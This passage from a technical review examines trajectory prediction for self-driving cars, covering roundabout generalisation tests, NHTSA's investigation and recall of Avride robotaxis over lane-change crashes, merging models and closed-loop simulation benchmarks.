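A model that works well at one roundabout may have learned patterns specific to that roundabout's lanes. Breuer and colleagues designed a test for this using the openDD dataset. Researchers train a model on six roundabouts and test it on a seventh, which has lanes that let some drivers bypass the central part. In a harder version, they also remove the only training roundabout with a similar layout. The paper proposes these tests but gives no results.

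Schumann's team tested a larger change by training the four models on Argoverse 2, which comes mostly from the US, and testing them on the German roundabouts in rounD. They then fine-tuned the models with a short period of extra training on rounD.

| Model | minADE, Argoverse 2 only | minADE, fine-tuned | minADE, rounD only | AUC, Argoverse 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 m | 1.82 m | 1.74 m | 0.984 |
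| FJMP | 5.81 m | 2.61 m | 2.02 m | 0.966 |
| AutoBot | 5.00 m | 1.88 m | 1.65 m | 0.974 |
| Wayformer | 3.21 m | 1.27 m | 1.36 m | 0.978 |

Without fine-tuning, the distance errors were roughly two to three times those of models trained on rounD. AUC hardly changed, and Wayformer's was slightly higher. The models were apparently much worse at predicting where cars would go on a roundabout than who would go first. However, the calibration errors were between 0.42 and 0.50, so a planner couldn't have used the probabilities as they were.

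Fine-tuning took only a twentieth as many passes through the data as training on rounD from scratch, and it removed most of the extra distance error. But the researchers chose the test cases at random from rounD, so the fine-tuned models had probably seen the same roundabouts in training. The result shows that a model can adapt to a place once developers have recordings from it, but not how well it would do at a new roundabout. The test also changed the country, junction type and recording method all at once, so we can't say how much of the error came from German driving habits.

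Simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time. *CARLA-Round* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to create 449 trajectories at a single roundabout, with five levels of traffic and five types of weather. The best model's average error rose from 0.24 metres in the lightest traffic to 0.48 in the heaviest, and from 0.28 metres in clear weather at noon to 0.42 in hard rain.

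The traffic result is plausible, since more cars mean more yielding. The rain result is harder to interpret, because the researchers programmed how much each type of weather slowed the simulated drivers. Some of the averages may also rest on very few cases. The lightest traffic accounts for about 8% of the data, which would be around five of the 68 test trajectories.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the simulation-trained model on one real roundabout from rounD. Its average error was 0.312 metres, 67% higher than the 0.187 metres of a model trained on rounD itself. They consider this a good result because their model had 344 times less training data. But the 344 comes from comparing 314 whole trajectories with 108,000 training samples, and one trajectory of about 20 seconds can provide many samples. The model also did slightly better on the real roundabout than on its simulated test set,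 where its error was 0.345 metres, so the real cases may have been easier. These errors aren't comparable with those in *STEP*, because Zhou and colleagues don't state how far ahead their models forecast.

Researchers can use the INTERACTION dataset to compare driving habits between countries, which they can't do with simulated drivers. It includes roundabouts in the US, Germany and China, all with the same basic rule that entering vehicles yield to those already inside. Researchers could train a model on data from two countries and test it on the third, although differences in the roundabouts' layouts might also affect the results.

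People drive on the right in all the countries that INTERACTION covers. To prepare a model for Britain, a developer could mirror the recordings so that traffic circulates clockwise. That would correct the geometry, but the model would still learn which gaps German, Chinese or American drivers consider large enough.

A video of a self-driving car passing smoothly through a London roundabout wouldn't show that the car had predicted the other drivers well, because it may have arrived when there was a large gap. To show how well its cars handle roundabouts, a company would need to publish how many times they entered busy ones, how often other drivers had to brake for them, and how often a supervisor took over. It would also need a lot of entries, because even 300 in a row without a problem would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1%.

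## Merging and lane changes: the Avride crashes and the problem of excessive caution

Drivers can usually stop and wait for a gap before entering a roundabout, but when they need to change lanes, they are already moving alongside the people who have to make room, and their lane may be about to end. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Avride's robotaxis had moved into lanes that other vehicles were using.

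### The crashes in Dallas and Austin

Avride has offered rides in Dallas through Uber since December 2025. NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26-003, on 6 May 2026, after reviewing videos of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. In some, Avride's cars changed lanes into vehicles beside them, or into those vehicles' paths. In others, they failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane, or for vehicles moving slowly or stopped ahead. Some hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA wrote that this driving might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

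Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (KERA News) that one car hit the door of a parked truck in December 2025, causing the only reported injury, which was minor. Another car merged into a van while avoiding a truck.

Every car had an operator in the driver's seat, but Jones found only one report of an operator trying to intervene. The operators may have had very little time. Two cars 1.9 metres wide, each in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane, have 1.8 metres between them. If one moves over at 1 metre per second, they touch in 1.8 seconds. In that time, the operator has to recognise that this lane change, unlike most, is a mistake and then steer back.

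In a response quoted in *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, Avride said that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events. Jones also mentions crashes in which other drivers turned into the robotaxis. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, Avride added that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, a claim that outsiders would need the mileage figures to check.

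### What the recall covers

Avride's August recall report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), covers 223 vehicles. Avride wrote that its software could make them veer, merge or move sideways into the next lane without giving way to a vehicle there or keeping a safe distance from it. This included abrupt steering in response to a developing conflict.

NHTSA's opening document lists 18 report entries, but three are versions of the same report, so it covers 16 crashes. Avride wrote that NHTSA had opened the investigation over 21 incidents, reported between December 2025 and April 2026, and didn't explain the other five. NHTSA may have added some when it asked for more information on 26 June, and Avride may have given the updated total as the number at the opening.

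The documents also differ on which software was defective. Avride's recall covers versions before its release of 14 July 2026. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), limits the problem to versions before RC-01-05, which Avride released in January. But Avride attributes the fix to that update and two later ones, the last of which reached all its cars on 27 April. If the fix required all three updates, cars running only the January version still had at least part of the problem.

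Avride said the cause was "scenario-dependent constraints" under which its software could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". That doesn't establish whether detection, prediction or planning failed. Zoox said its prediction was too confident in the Las Vegas crash, whereas Avride attributes the confidence to the manoeuvre. Avride's software might have failed to detect the other vehicle, forecast that it would make room, or forecast its movement well but accepted too small a margin.

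Avride's fixes don't show whether prediction or planning was at fault either. The company restricted sideways manoeuvres and the lanes its cars could move into, and it blocked lane changes when the software identified a potential conflict. These are limits on the planner, but a company can use such limits to contain bad predictions. Blocking lane changes also depends on prediction, because the software has to foresee a conflict before it can block the manoeuvre.

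Avride identified this defect on 13 August, after reviewing the incidents, and concluded that software it had already installed had resolved it. The company doesn't describe the three updates as a response to the defect, and it published no test results. The July release adds a collision warning for the operator in case the behaviour recurs. That release had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August, and Avride planned to finish the rollout by the end of the month.

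The recall deals only with sideways movement. It doesn't mention failing to brake for a vehicle entering the lane or hitting a stationary object, although NHTSA is investigating both. The investigation is apparently still open, since The Machine Record, an independent register of incidents, lists no step in it after the recall, though the register may be incomplete.

Avride's cars continued to have conflicts during lane changes after the fixes. In a May 2026 report to NHTSA (2026), Avride said its car set off from a red light in the centre lane, signalled and began to move left. The driver behind had also moved left and tried to overtake. The left lane may well have been clear when the Avride car chose it. The Avride car was doing 7 mph, and its low speed may have helped create the conflict by prompting the driver behind to pull out.

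### Why merging is circular

A merging car should act according to whether another driver will make room, but that driver's decision depends in turn on what the car does. The table shows invented penalties for a self-driving car trying to merge in front of another driver. Lower numbers are better.

| | Driver makes room | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | Car 0, driver 2 | Car 100, driver 100 |
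| Car waits | Car 5, driver 3 | Car 5, driver 0 |

The driver does better to make room if the car merges, with a penalty of 2 instead of 100, and to hold speed if the car waits. Both outcomes are stable because neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Drivers will therefore rarely make room for a car that always waits, and recordings of those encounters will make its caution look justified.

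Let *p* be the chance that the driver makes room if the car merges. The expected penalty for merging is then 100(1 − *p*), and the penalty for waiting is always 5, so the car should merge only if *p* is above 0.95.

As a third option, real drivers can signal and edge towards the line. Suppose this carries a penalty of 1 if the other driver makes room, because the merge is slightly slower, and 7 if the other driver doesn't and the car has to move back.

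| Chance that the driver makes room | Merge | Edge over | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 5.8 | 5 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 20 | 2.2 | 5 | Edge over |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 5 | Merge |

With these penalties, edging over is best whenever *p* is between about 0.33 and 0.99. This is a form of contingency planning, and it works only if the car can still return to its lane safely. If another vehicle has moved up behind it, or the driver swerves instead of slowing, the penalty for a failed attempt could be far higher than 7.

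### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied what happens when a robot moving through a crowd does not account for pedestrians' cooperation. Once the crowd is dense enough, a planner that forecasts each person separately can classify every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

Trautman and Krause argued that more precise forecasts of each person's path would not address the main problem, because a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk without it. Researchers had tried to make these forecasts more precise because, if the model isn't sure where each person will be in three seconds, the areas they might occupy soon cover the whole corridor.

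For example, four people, each 60 centimetres wide, walk side by side down a corridor 4 metres wide towards a robot that is also 60 centimetres wide. If they space themselves evenly, every gap is 32 centimetres and the robot can't pass. But if two neighbours each move 15 centimetres aside, the gap between them becomes 62 centimetres, enough for the robot to pass. People constantly make room for each other this way, but a forecast of where they would walk if the robot weren't there omits these movements.

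Trautman and Krause's solution was to include the robot in the joint forecast:

p(*R*, *A*, *B*) ∝ *ψ*(*R*, *A*, *B*) × p(*R*) × p(*A*) × p(*B*)

*R* is the robot's path, and *A* and *B* are the paths of two pedestrians. The last three terms are the separate forecasts. The term *ψ* is close to zero when any two paths come too near each other, so it removes the combinations in which people collide. The remaining combinations include some in which everyone shifts a little, and the robot follows its own path from a likely combination.

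They tested this on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, where the planned paths were about as good as the pedestrians' own, or better. A planner that only made the individual forecasts more precise was still far too cautious. But people in a recording can't react to a robot, so the test couldn't show whether they would have made room for one.

The same thing can happen on a motorway. Suppose traffic is moving steadily with 25 metres between cars, and a planner requires 20 clear metres in front of and behind its own 5-metre car. It needs a 45-metre gap, which it will never find if it forecasts that everyone will hold their speed. A driver who slowed by 2 metres per second (4.5 mph) for ten seconds would open the missing 20 metres.

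Trautman and Krause's formula can also make a planner too optimistic. Because *ψ* removes nearly every outcome in which two road users insist on the same space, the model implies that someone will always give way. A car that merges on that assumption is relying on the other driver to prevent a crash.

### Forecasting the response to a merge

Conditional prediction takes the car's own plan into account, so it can supply *p* directly. But the models learn from recordings, in which drivers don't merge at random.

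Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 encounters between a merging driver and another driver in the next lane (the numbers are invented). In 300 of them, the other driver slows down early, and the merging driver goes ahead in 290. In the remaining 700, the other driver holds speed. The merging driver goes ahead anyway in only ten of these, and in six of those ten the other driver brakes in time to make room.

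The other person made room in 296 of the 300 attempted merges, or 98.7%. A model that learned this figure would put *p* above the 0.95 threshold and merge. But the figure is high because drivers mostly merged when someone had already let them in. If the self-driving car merged in all 1,000 encounters, and the people holding speed made room 60% of the time, as they did in the recorded attempts, only 720 people, or 72%, would make room.

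A better model would use the other driver's speed to distinguish the two groups. It would correctly estimate 60% for drivers who hold their speed, but from only ten examples. The forecast matters most for planning in situations that human drivers avoided, so the recordings contain few examples of them. Adding more recordings helps slowly because they contain the same bias.

Game-based planning derives the response from what the other driver is assumed to want. Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, inferred these preferences from recorded driving, such as a preference for staying in lane and avoiding collisions. For each plan that the car considers, their planner works out the human's best response:

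*h*\*(*c*) = the *h* that maximises *R*ₕ(*c*, *h*)

*c* is the car's plan, *h* is what the human does, and *R*ₕ is how much the human likes the result. The car then chooses the plan that works out best for itself, given the human's response.

The simulated car used tactics that nobody had programmed. It moved in front of a human driver to make them slow down. At a junction it backed up slightly, which encouraged the human to go first. People in a driving simulator generally responded in the intended way.

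In the merging table, this method predicts that the driver will make room, because a penalty of 2 is better than 100. It therefore sets *p* to 1, and the car merges every time. If 10% of drivers are looking at a phone and don't react, the true expected penalty for merging is 10, twice the penalty for waiting. Drivers may also have different preferences from those in the model, such as a much stronger dislike of losing a place in the queue. Sadigh and colleagues simplified further by assuming the driver knew the car's next few moves, when a real driver sees only an indicator and some sideways movement.

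The car can reduce this risk by watching for a response before it commits. Suppose that 90% of drivers are attentive and would make room, so the odds are 9 to 1. When the car signals and edges over, 80% of attentive drivers slow within a second, and 5% of inattentive ones happen to slow anyway. If the driver slows, the odds become

9 × (0.80 / 0.05) = 144 to 1

or 99.3%, which is enough to merge. If the driver doesn't slow, the odds fall to about 1.9 to 1, or 65%, and the car should hold its position near the line or go back. This calculation again depends on the invented 80% and 5%, and a developer would have to measure those figures for its own cars. Drivers may respond differently to a robotaxi, especially if they have learned that it always gives way.

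### Forecasting drivers who cut in

Avride's cars also failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane. Here the other driver starts the manoeuvre, and the self-driving car has to recognise it early enough to brake gently.

Suppose a car is closing on a slower vehicle at 8 metres per second (18 mph), and the vehicle is about to cut in from 25 metres ahead. To match its speed without touching it, the self-driving car has to slow by at least

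*a* = *u*² / 2*d*

where *u* is the closing speed and *d* is the remaining distance. If it brakes immediately, this comes to 64 / 50 = 1.3 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. After 2.5 seconds, only 5 metres remain and the car has to brake at 6.4, close to the limit that Uber had set in Tempe.

*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) tested a delay of about this length in simulation. A car that predicted the lane change responded about 2.5 seconds earlier than one that only reacted, and it avoided a collision that the reactive car did not. Early braking reduced the peak deceleration by 31.5%, and steering aside reduced it by 91%. But steering is gentler only if the next lane is free. Avride's recall covers abrupt steering into the next lane in response to a conflict, and one of the company's cars hit the van while avoiding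 a truck.

The early signs of a lane change are weak. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) lists slight sideways drift, a small change of heading and a gradual change of speed. Drivers staying in their lane also show all of these signs, particularly in dense traffic.

*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) tested how early a model can tell the difference. It used about 50,000 short scenes from two US freeways, I-80 and US-101, and from the highD collection of drone recordings. The model, DSiGAT, receives three seconds of movement for up to six neighbouring vehicles and predicts whether each will keep its lane, move left or move right, and where it will be over the next four seconds.

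The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted lane changes that happened) and recall (the share of actual lane changes that the model predicted). A perfect score is 100.

| Lane changes | 3 seconds before | 2 seconds | 1 second | Just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-80, left | 89.3 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 95.6 |
| I-80, right | 87.1 | 89.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| US-101, left | 92.3 | 95.1 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
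| US-101, right | 89.7 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 96.2 |
| highD, left | 91.2 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 97.9 |
| highD, right | 89.5 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 96.3 |

The times are less impressive than they look because Asamoah and colleagues count down to the moment when the vehicle is first recorded in its new lane. By then it has presumably crossed part of the line, so the last column describes a manoeuvre that is already plainly visible. Even three seconds earlier, some drivers will have started to move over.

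The researchers also removed many ambiguous cases. They took lane-keeping scenes only from stretches at least five seconds away from any lane change, and excluded vehicles that changed lanes and went back within five seconds. Drivers who start to move over and then change their minds often cause false alarms in traffic. Several of the remaining failures were still of this kind, with the model classifying a small drift as a lane change.

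About 13% of the left lane changes and 16% of the right lane changes that DSiGAT predicted on I-80 didn't happen. The share would be much higher in ordinary traffic, because half of the test scenes were built around a vehicle that was about to change lanes. Suppose only 20 of every 1,000 nearby vehicles will change lanes in the next four seconds. With a recall of 91%, the model would detect 18 of them. According to the results table, it also predicts a lane change for 5.3% of vehicles that keep their lane, which would add 52 false alarms, so only about one warning in four would be right.

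Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. The study reports 90.12% overall accuracy on I-80 but higher recall for each of the three classes, which is impossible if all these figures describe the same predictions. The recall figures in the text also differ from those in the table. On all three roads, though, forecasts improve as the lane change gets closer, and this pattern doesn't depend on the discrepancies.

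Another weakness of DSiGAT is that it averages its predicted paths for the three manoeuvres, weighted by probability. If it assigns equal probability to keeping the lane and moving left, the forecast ends up near the lane line, where the vehicle is least likely to stay. This is the same kind of mistake as sending the hatchback into the fence. A planner would do better with the three separate paths and their probabilities.

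A car's own sensors would give the model less accurate input than cameras above the road. When Asamoah and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 (20 centimetres for positions) to the input, accuracy fell from 90% to 83%, and a quarter of the predicted lane changes to the right were false. The model also takes 168 milliseconds per scene on a powerful data-centre chip, while Zoox's software recalculates its forecasts in 100 milliseconds.

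Some of this difficulty comes from predicting further into the future. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* also used highD, with a test set split evenly between lane changes and lane keeping. Its better model was 99.5% accurate at predicting whether a vehicle would change lanes within one second, 95.2% within four and 89.2% within six. Information about surrounding vehicles helped mainly with the longer predictions, for which the vehicle's own movement is less informative.

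That study also measured how often the forecast flipped. Its method updates the previous probability with each new observation. The forecast flipped about a third less often than that of a similar model that looked only at the last few frames, with comparable accuracy. Steadier forecasts help the planner, because a car that brakes and releases every time a neighbour drifts is uncomfortable and hard for other road users to predict.

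Sometimes the best clue that a driver will change lanes is the surrounding traffic. In a June 2026 crash that Avride reported to NHTSA (2026), an SUV slightly ahead in the right-hand lane moved into the Avride car's lane without signalling. Avride called the lane change unsafe, but also wrote that traffic ahead of the SUV had stopped. A driver approaching stopped traffic beside a moving lane has an obvious reason to change lanes, and software could use that to anticipate the lane change before the SUV moves sideways.

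Because only one warning in four is correct, a car can't brake hard at each one. It can ease off the accelerator slightly, which does little harm if the warning is false, and brake harder if the other vehicle keeps moving into its lane. In the earlier example, slowing at 1.3 metres per second squared for half a second would reduce the car's speed by only 1.5 mph. A planner that waits until a cut-in is nearly certain loses the chance to slow early.

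### What hesitation costs

Developers set how assertive a car is partly through the penalties in its planner. If the car in the merging table can only merge or wait, it should merge when *p* is above

1 − *W* / *C*

where *W* is the penalty for waiting and *C* is the penalty for a collision. With penalties of 5 and 100, the threshold is 0.95. If the lane is about to end and waiting costs 20, it falls to 0.80. A human driver near the end of a slip road also accepts gaps that they would have refused earlier. For a robotaxi, the danger is that a developer who wants shorter journeys raises *W* and gets more collisions along with the time saved.

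Insisting on large gaps has a cost that rises quickly. If cars pass at random at an average rate of *λ* per second, and the merging car needs a gap of *τ* seconds, its average wait is

(e^(*λτ*) − *λτ* − 1) / *λ*

With one car every two seconds, the results are:

| Gap the car insists on | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 99 seconds |

Doubling the required gap makes the wait about 11 times as long. If instead one driver in five would slow down to let the car in, it would wait for about five drivers, or ten seconds, however large a gap it wanted. (Real traffic bunches up more than this formula assumes.)

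Stopping also makes the next merge harder. A car that accelerates from rest to 65 mph at 3 metres per second squared takes nearly ten seconds and falls about 140 metres behind traffic moving at that speed, so it needs a gap almost five seconds longer than a car that joins at full speed. If a four-second gap would have been enough while it was moving, it now needs one of nearly nine seconds, and its average wait is about two and a half minutes. In practice someone would probably brake for it first, so the cautious car shifts some of the risk to other drivers, including those who might hit it from behind.

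On a city street, the usual problem is a blocked lane. A robotaxi can wait safely behind a double-parked truck for a while, but the truck may not move for half an hour, and the traffic behind has to get around both vehicles. NHTSA's earlier inquiry into Cruise covered immobilised cars, among other things.

Avride's constraints should prevent a car from moving into a van that is already beside it. They are easy to justify in that case, because the lane change would save the robotaxi a few seconds at most. They are harder to judge in dense traffic, where nearly every lane change involves a potential conflict until someone makes room. If the software blocks all of these lane changes, the car will stay behind the truck. If it lets the car signal and edge over, the car may get through, but the software then has to judge the other driver's response correctly.

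To show that it had found a reasonable balance, Avride would need to publish how many lane changes its cars attempted before and after the updates, how many they abandoned, and how often another driver had to brake hard. Without those figures, fewer crashes could mean that the cars had become better at merging or that they had mostly stopped changing lanes.

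## Simulated driving: does better prediction make a better driver?

We can't tell from Avride's filings whether more accurate forecasts would have prevented its lane-change crashes. We couldn't tell from a benchmark like Waymo's either, because recorded traffic doesn't respond to what a car does. Researchers can get closer to an answer by connecting a prediction model to a planner and using them to drive a simulated car. In this closed-loop test, the model forecasts everyone's movements, the planner chooses a path, and the simulator moves the car a short distance along it, then moves the other road users. The cycle repeats from the new positions, often ten times a second.

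### An early experiment with eight predictors

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues tested eight prediction models in SUMMIT, a simulator with real-world maps and dense traffic. Two assumed constant velocity or constant acceleration, two looked up similar past movements, and four were neural networks. Two larger networks were too slow to include.

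Each model worked with two planners. RVO treats every forecast as certain and plans only a short time ahead, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other people's reactions to the car. Both controlled only the car's speed. A separate algorithm steered it along a fixed 50-metre route, so we can't apply the results directly to lane changes.

The driving score combined safety, average speed and comfort over 50 scenarios. DESPOT hardly ever crashed, so the researchers counted how often the car came within a metre of someone.

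They first measured each model's average error on recordings from the same simulator, and found no reliable relationship between that error and how well the car drove. With the DESPOT planner, the car tended to drive better when the model had larger errors, though this could be chance. When they measured the errors again while the car was driving with each model, smaller errors went with better driving for both planners.

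Tran and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch between prediction error on recorded data and driving performance to the way a model's forecasts change what happens next. If one model forecasts that a pedestrian will step out, the car slows and the pedestrian crosses. If another forecasts that the pedestrian will wait, the car keeps going and the pedestrian does wait. A recording can contain only one of these outcomes. By their calculation, this effect accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with the RVO planner and 70.3% with DESPOT.

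Those percentages are less reliable than they look. They measure how far a correlation coefficient moved toward −1, the value that would mean driving got steadily better as prediction errors got smaller. The published figures imply that the correlation went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from about +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With only eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the −0.51 is not significant. The percentages also aren't shares of a whole, because allowing for several guesses per road user closed 70% of the gap with RVO, which would bring the total to 147%. Bad driving may also cause prediction errors, since people near an erratic car are harder to predict.

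The time that a model takes also matters. Tran and colleagues ran the simulator in real time, then slowed it to about a tenth and a thirtieth of real time to give the planner longer to think. These are some of the driving scores with DESPOT, where higher is better:

| Model | Time per forecast | Real time | A tenth of real time | A thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
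| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (neural network) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Social KNN (looks up similar movements) | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

DESPOT needs many forecasts for each decision, so it can compare fewer plans when the prediction model is slow. A slow forecast also delays the car's reaction. At 30 mph, a car travels 3.3 metres in the 0.248 seconds that the slowest model takes to make one forecast.

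The planner did best with the constant-acceleration forecast even when it had 30 times as long to compute a plan. This may be because the simulated road users moved in simple ways, so a simple forecast was good enough.

*Closing the Loop* tested more recent models, including MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, in nuPlan, a simulator built from over 1,300 hours of real driving. Models that predicted more accurately on recordings didn't always drive better in the simulator. In some cases, versions with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well as or better than the originals. Leading models also differ little in prediction accuracy, with the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard within 8 centimetres of each other.

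*Closing the Loop* found that it matters whether forecasts stay steady from one moment to the next, but Tran and colleagues found that steadiness was only weakly related to driving performance. The planners may explain the difference, because those in *Closing the Loop* had to find a smooth path and steer along it, which is harder when forecasts keep changing.

### Three kinds of simulated traffic

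A closed-loop test depends on how the simulator moves the other road users. The simplest method is to replay a recording. The planner controls the test car, while all other road users follow their recorded paths exactly.

Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), 20 metres behind another vehicle, which the simulator replaces with the test car. The test car wrongly forecasts that someone will cut in and slows to 20 metres per second. The replayed car behind doesn't brake, because it didn't brake in the recording. It closes the gap in four seconds and drives straight through the test car. If the simulator counts this as a crash, it penalises the test car for a collision that almost any real driver behind it would have avoided. If the simulator ignores collisions from behind, the test car can brake for no reason without penalty. Motorcycles hit two of Zoox's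 cars because the cars braked unnecessarily.

Replay can also make a bad plan look safe. Suppose the original driver signalled and edged over, and the driver in the next lane slowed down to make room. In the replay, that gap opens at the same moment even if the test car never signals. A model that predicts the other driver will make room is right every time, and a planner that merges without checking still avoids a collision. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, point out that a car trained on replayed traffic can learn to wait passively for a gap that is guaranteed to appear.

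In rule-based traffic, the other vehicles follow a formula. nuPlan can use the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a driver's acceleration to

*a* = *a*₀ × [1 − (*v* / *v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\* / *s*)²]

*v* is the driver's speed, *v*₀ is the speed they would like, and *a*₀ is their maximum acceleration. *s* is the gap to the vehicle in front and *s*\* is the gap they want, which grows with their speed and with how fast they are closing in. For example, a driver doing 20 metres per second who would like to do 30 might want a gap of 43.5 metres. If the test car merges only 20 metres ahead at 18 metres per second, and *a*₀ is 1.5, the formula gives

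1.5 × [1 − 0.20 − 4.74] = −5.9 metres per second squared

When a test car cuts in, the simulated driver always brakes hard and immediately. But the basic formula responds only to a vehicle already in front, so the driver never slows down for a test car signalling in the next lane. A planner that forces its way in will therefore always succeed, while one that signals and waits for someone to make room will have to wait until a gap happens to open.

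In learned traffic, a neural network predicts each road user's next movement from the current positions of everyone, including the test car. The simulator advances them all by a fraction of a second, and the network predicts again. The simulated drivers can make room early, hold their speed or hesitate, depending on what the network learned.

| Traffic | If the test car merges into a small gap | If it signals and waits | Main distortion |
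|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | The car behind may drive through it | A gap opens only if one opened in the recording | Nobody responds |
| Rule-based | The car behind always brakes | Nobody makes room | Everyone responds in the same way |
| Learned | The car behind may or may not brake | Someone may make room | Responses may be wrong where recordings are scarce |

*Closing the Loop* used replayed traffic so that every model would face the same road users. That makes the comparison fairer, but those road users can't react to the test car, and Tran and colleagues consider such reactions the most important factor.

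### Scores that account for driving

Closed-loop tests can take hours per model, so researchers have also looked for better ways to score forecasts and plans against recordings. One approach is to give more weight to errors that would change the car's plan. In Ivanovic and Pavone's head-on example, they multiplied each forecast's error by

1 + max(0, *g* − *g*₀)

where *g* measures how strongly the forecast affects the cost of the car's plan, and *g*₀ is the same measure for what really happened. With *g*₀ at 0.57, the forecast veering into the car's path (0.90) gets a weight of 1.33, and the one veering away (0.21) gets a weight of 1. (They report a 25% difference, which is correct if the higher score is the starting point.) They kept the measure independent of any particular planner so that developers with different planners could use it.

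Tran and colleagues' results suggest that counting only the road users who might affect the car's plan would help only a little. Doing so improved the correlation with driving performance by 0.17 with one planner and 0.20 with the other, while measuring errors during driving improved it by 0.77 and 1.16.

NAVSIM, a benchmark for complete driving systems, instead checks where a four-second plan would take the car among replayed traffic. Its score is

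*N* × *D* × (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*P*) / 12

*N* is 0 if the plan causes a serious collision and *D* is 0 if it leaves the road, so either error makes the whole score 0. *T* covers time to collision, *C* comfort and *P* progress. A plan that is perfect except for making half the expected progress still scores 79%.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes and reactive traffic. The two tests ranked eight systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For the seven systems with a published distance error, they report a correlation of −0.36 between that error and Bench2Drive results, which wasn't statistically significant. Recalculating it from their table gives about −0.14.

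Progress correlated more strongly with the Bench2Drive driving score (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). Most of the systems scored between 98 and 99 for collisions on NAVSIM, so their collision scores barely distinguish them. The Bench2Drive score also depends directly on how much of the route a car completes.

The SafeDrive system had the best NAVSIM score for avoiding collisions and ranked third overall, but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the Bench2Drive ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also write that the scoring rules used in this comparison report slow driving separately, so the cause may be something else.

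Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, let the situation determine what a good forecast is. On an empty highway, a planner mainly needs one accurate trajectory. At a busy junction, it may be more useful to have a wide range of possible trajectories. Their score for a predictor is

*P* × spread − (1 − *P*) × error

A small neural network estimates *P*, the probability that the situation is critical. The spread is proportional to the area that the predicted positions cover. If the positions have a standard deviation of 3 metres along the road and 1 metre across it, the spread is 3.

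The researchers ran three prediction models, MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer, with the same planner in 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes. They compared each prediction score with the car's safety, comfort and efficiency. The researchers' own score had a correlation of +0.18 to +0.27 with overall driving performance. The usual error scores had correlations between −0.34 and −0.42, meaning the car tended to drive worse in scenarios where the forecast was more accurate.

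The correlations don't show that accurate forecasts cause bad driving. They compare different scenarios, and a slow, crowded street can be easy to forecast but hard to drive through. Even a correlation of 0.27 explains only about 7% of the variation in performance, and the correlation with collisions was weaker, at −0.11 to −0.16.

The score also rewards a wider spread, even when the prediction is less accurate. Doubling the standard deviations in both directions raises the spread from 3 to 12. If *P* is 0.9, the total rises from 2.6 to 10.5 even if the error triples from 1 metre to 3. A model could therefore score well by predicting that a cyclist might go almost anywhere, and a planner given that forecast would freeze. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to places a road user could physically reach.

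### When plans close to the human path crash

Some failures in closed-loop tests have little to do with other road users. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) tested VaVAM, a system that goes from camera images to a driving path. They used HUGSIM, which reconstructs recorded streets in realistic 3D and adds reactive traffic. Plans are usually scored by their distance from the path a human driver took. By that measure, VaVAM's plans were better in the episodes that ended in a collision, with a median distance of 1.2 metres, than in the episodes it completed, where the median was 2.0 metres.

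This finding comes from one system and only 34 scenes, and it wasn't a controlled comparison. In slow traffic, plans are short and can't stray far from the human path, but there are more obstacles to hit. When a crash ends an episode early, the car also has less time to drift from that path.

The researchers point to another reason, which is that a plan can be close to the human path and still be impossible to follow. Suppose a plan gives the car's position every half second on a straight road, and the positions are alternately 20 centimetres too far forward and 20 centimetres too far back. The average error is excellent. But to hit every point, the car would have to alternate between speeding up and braking at

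4 × 0.2 / 0.5² = 3.2 metres per second squared

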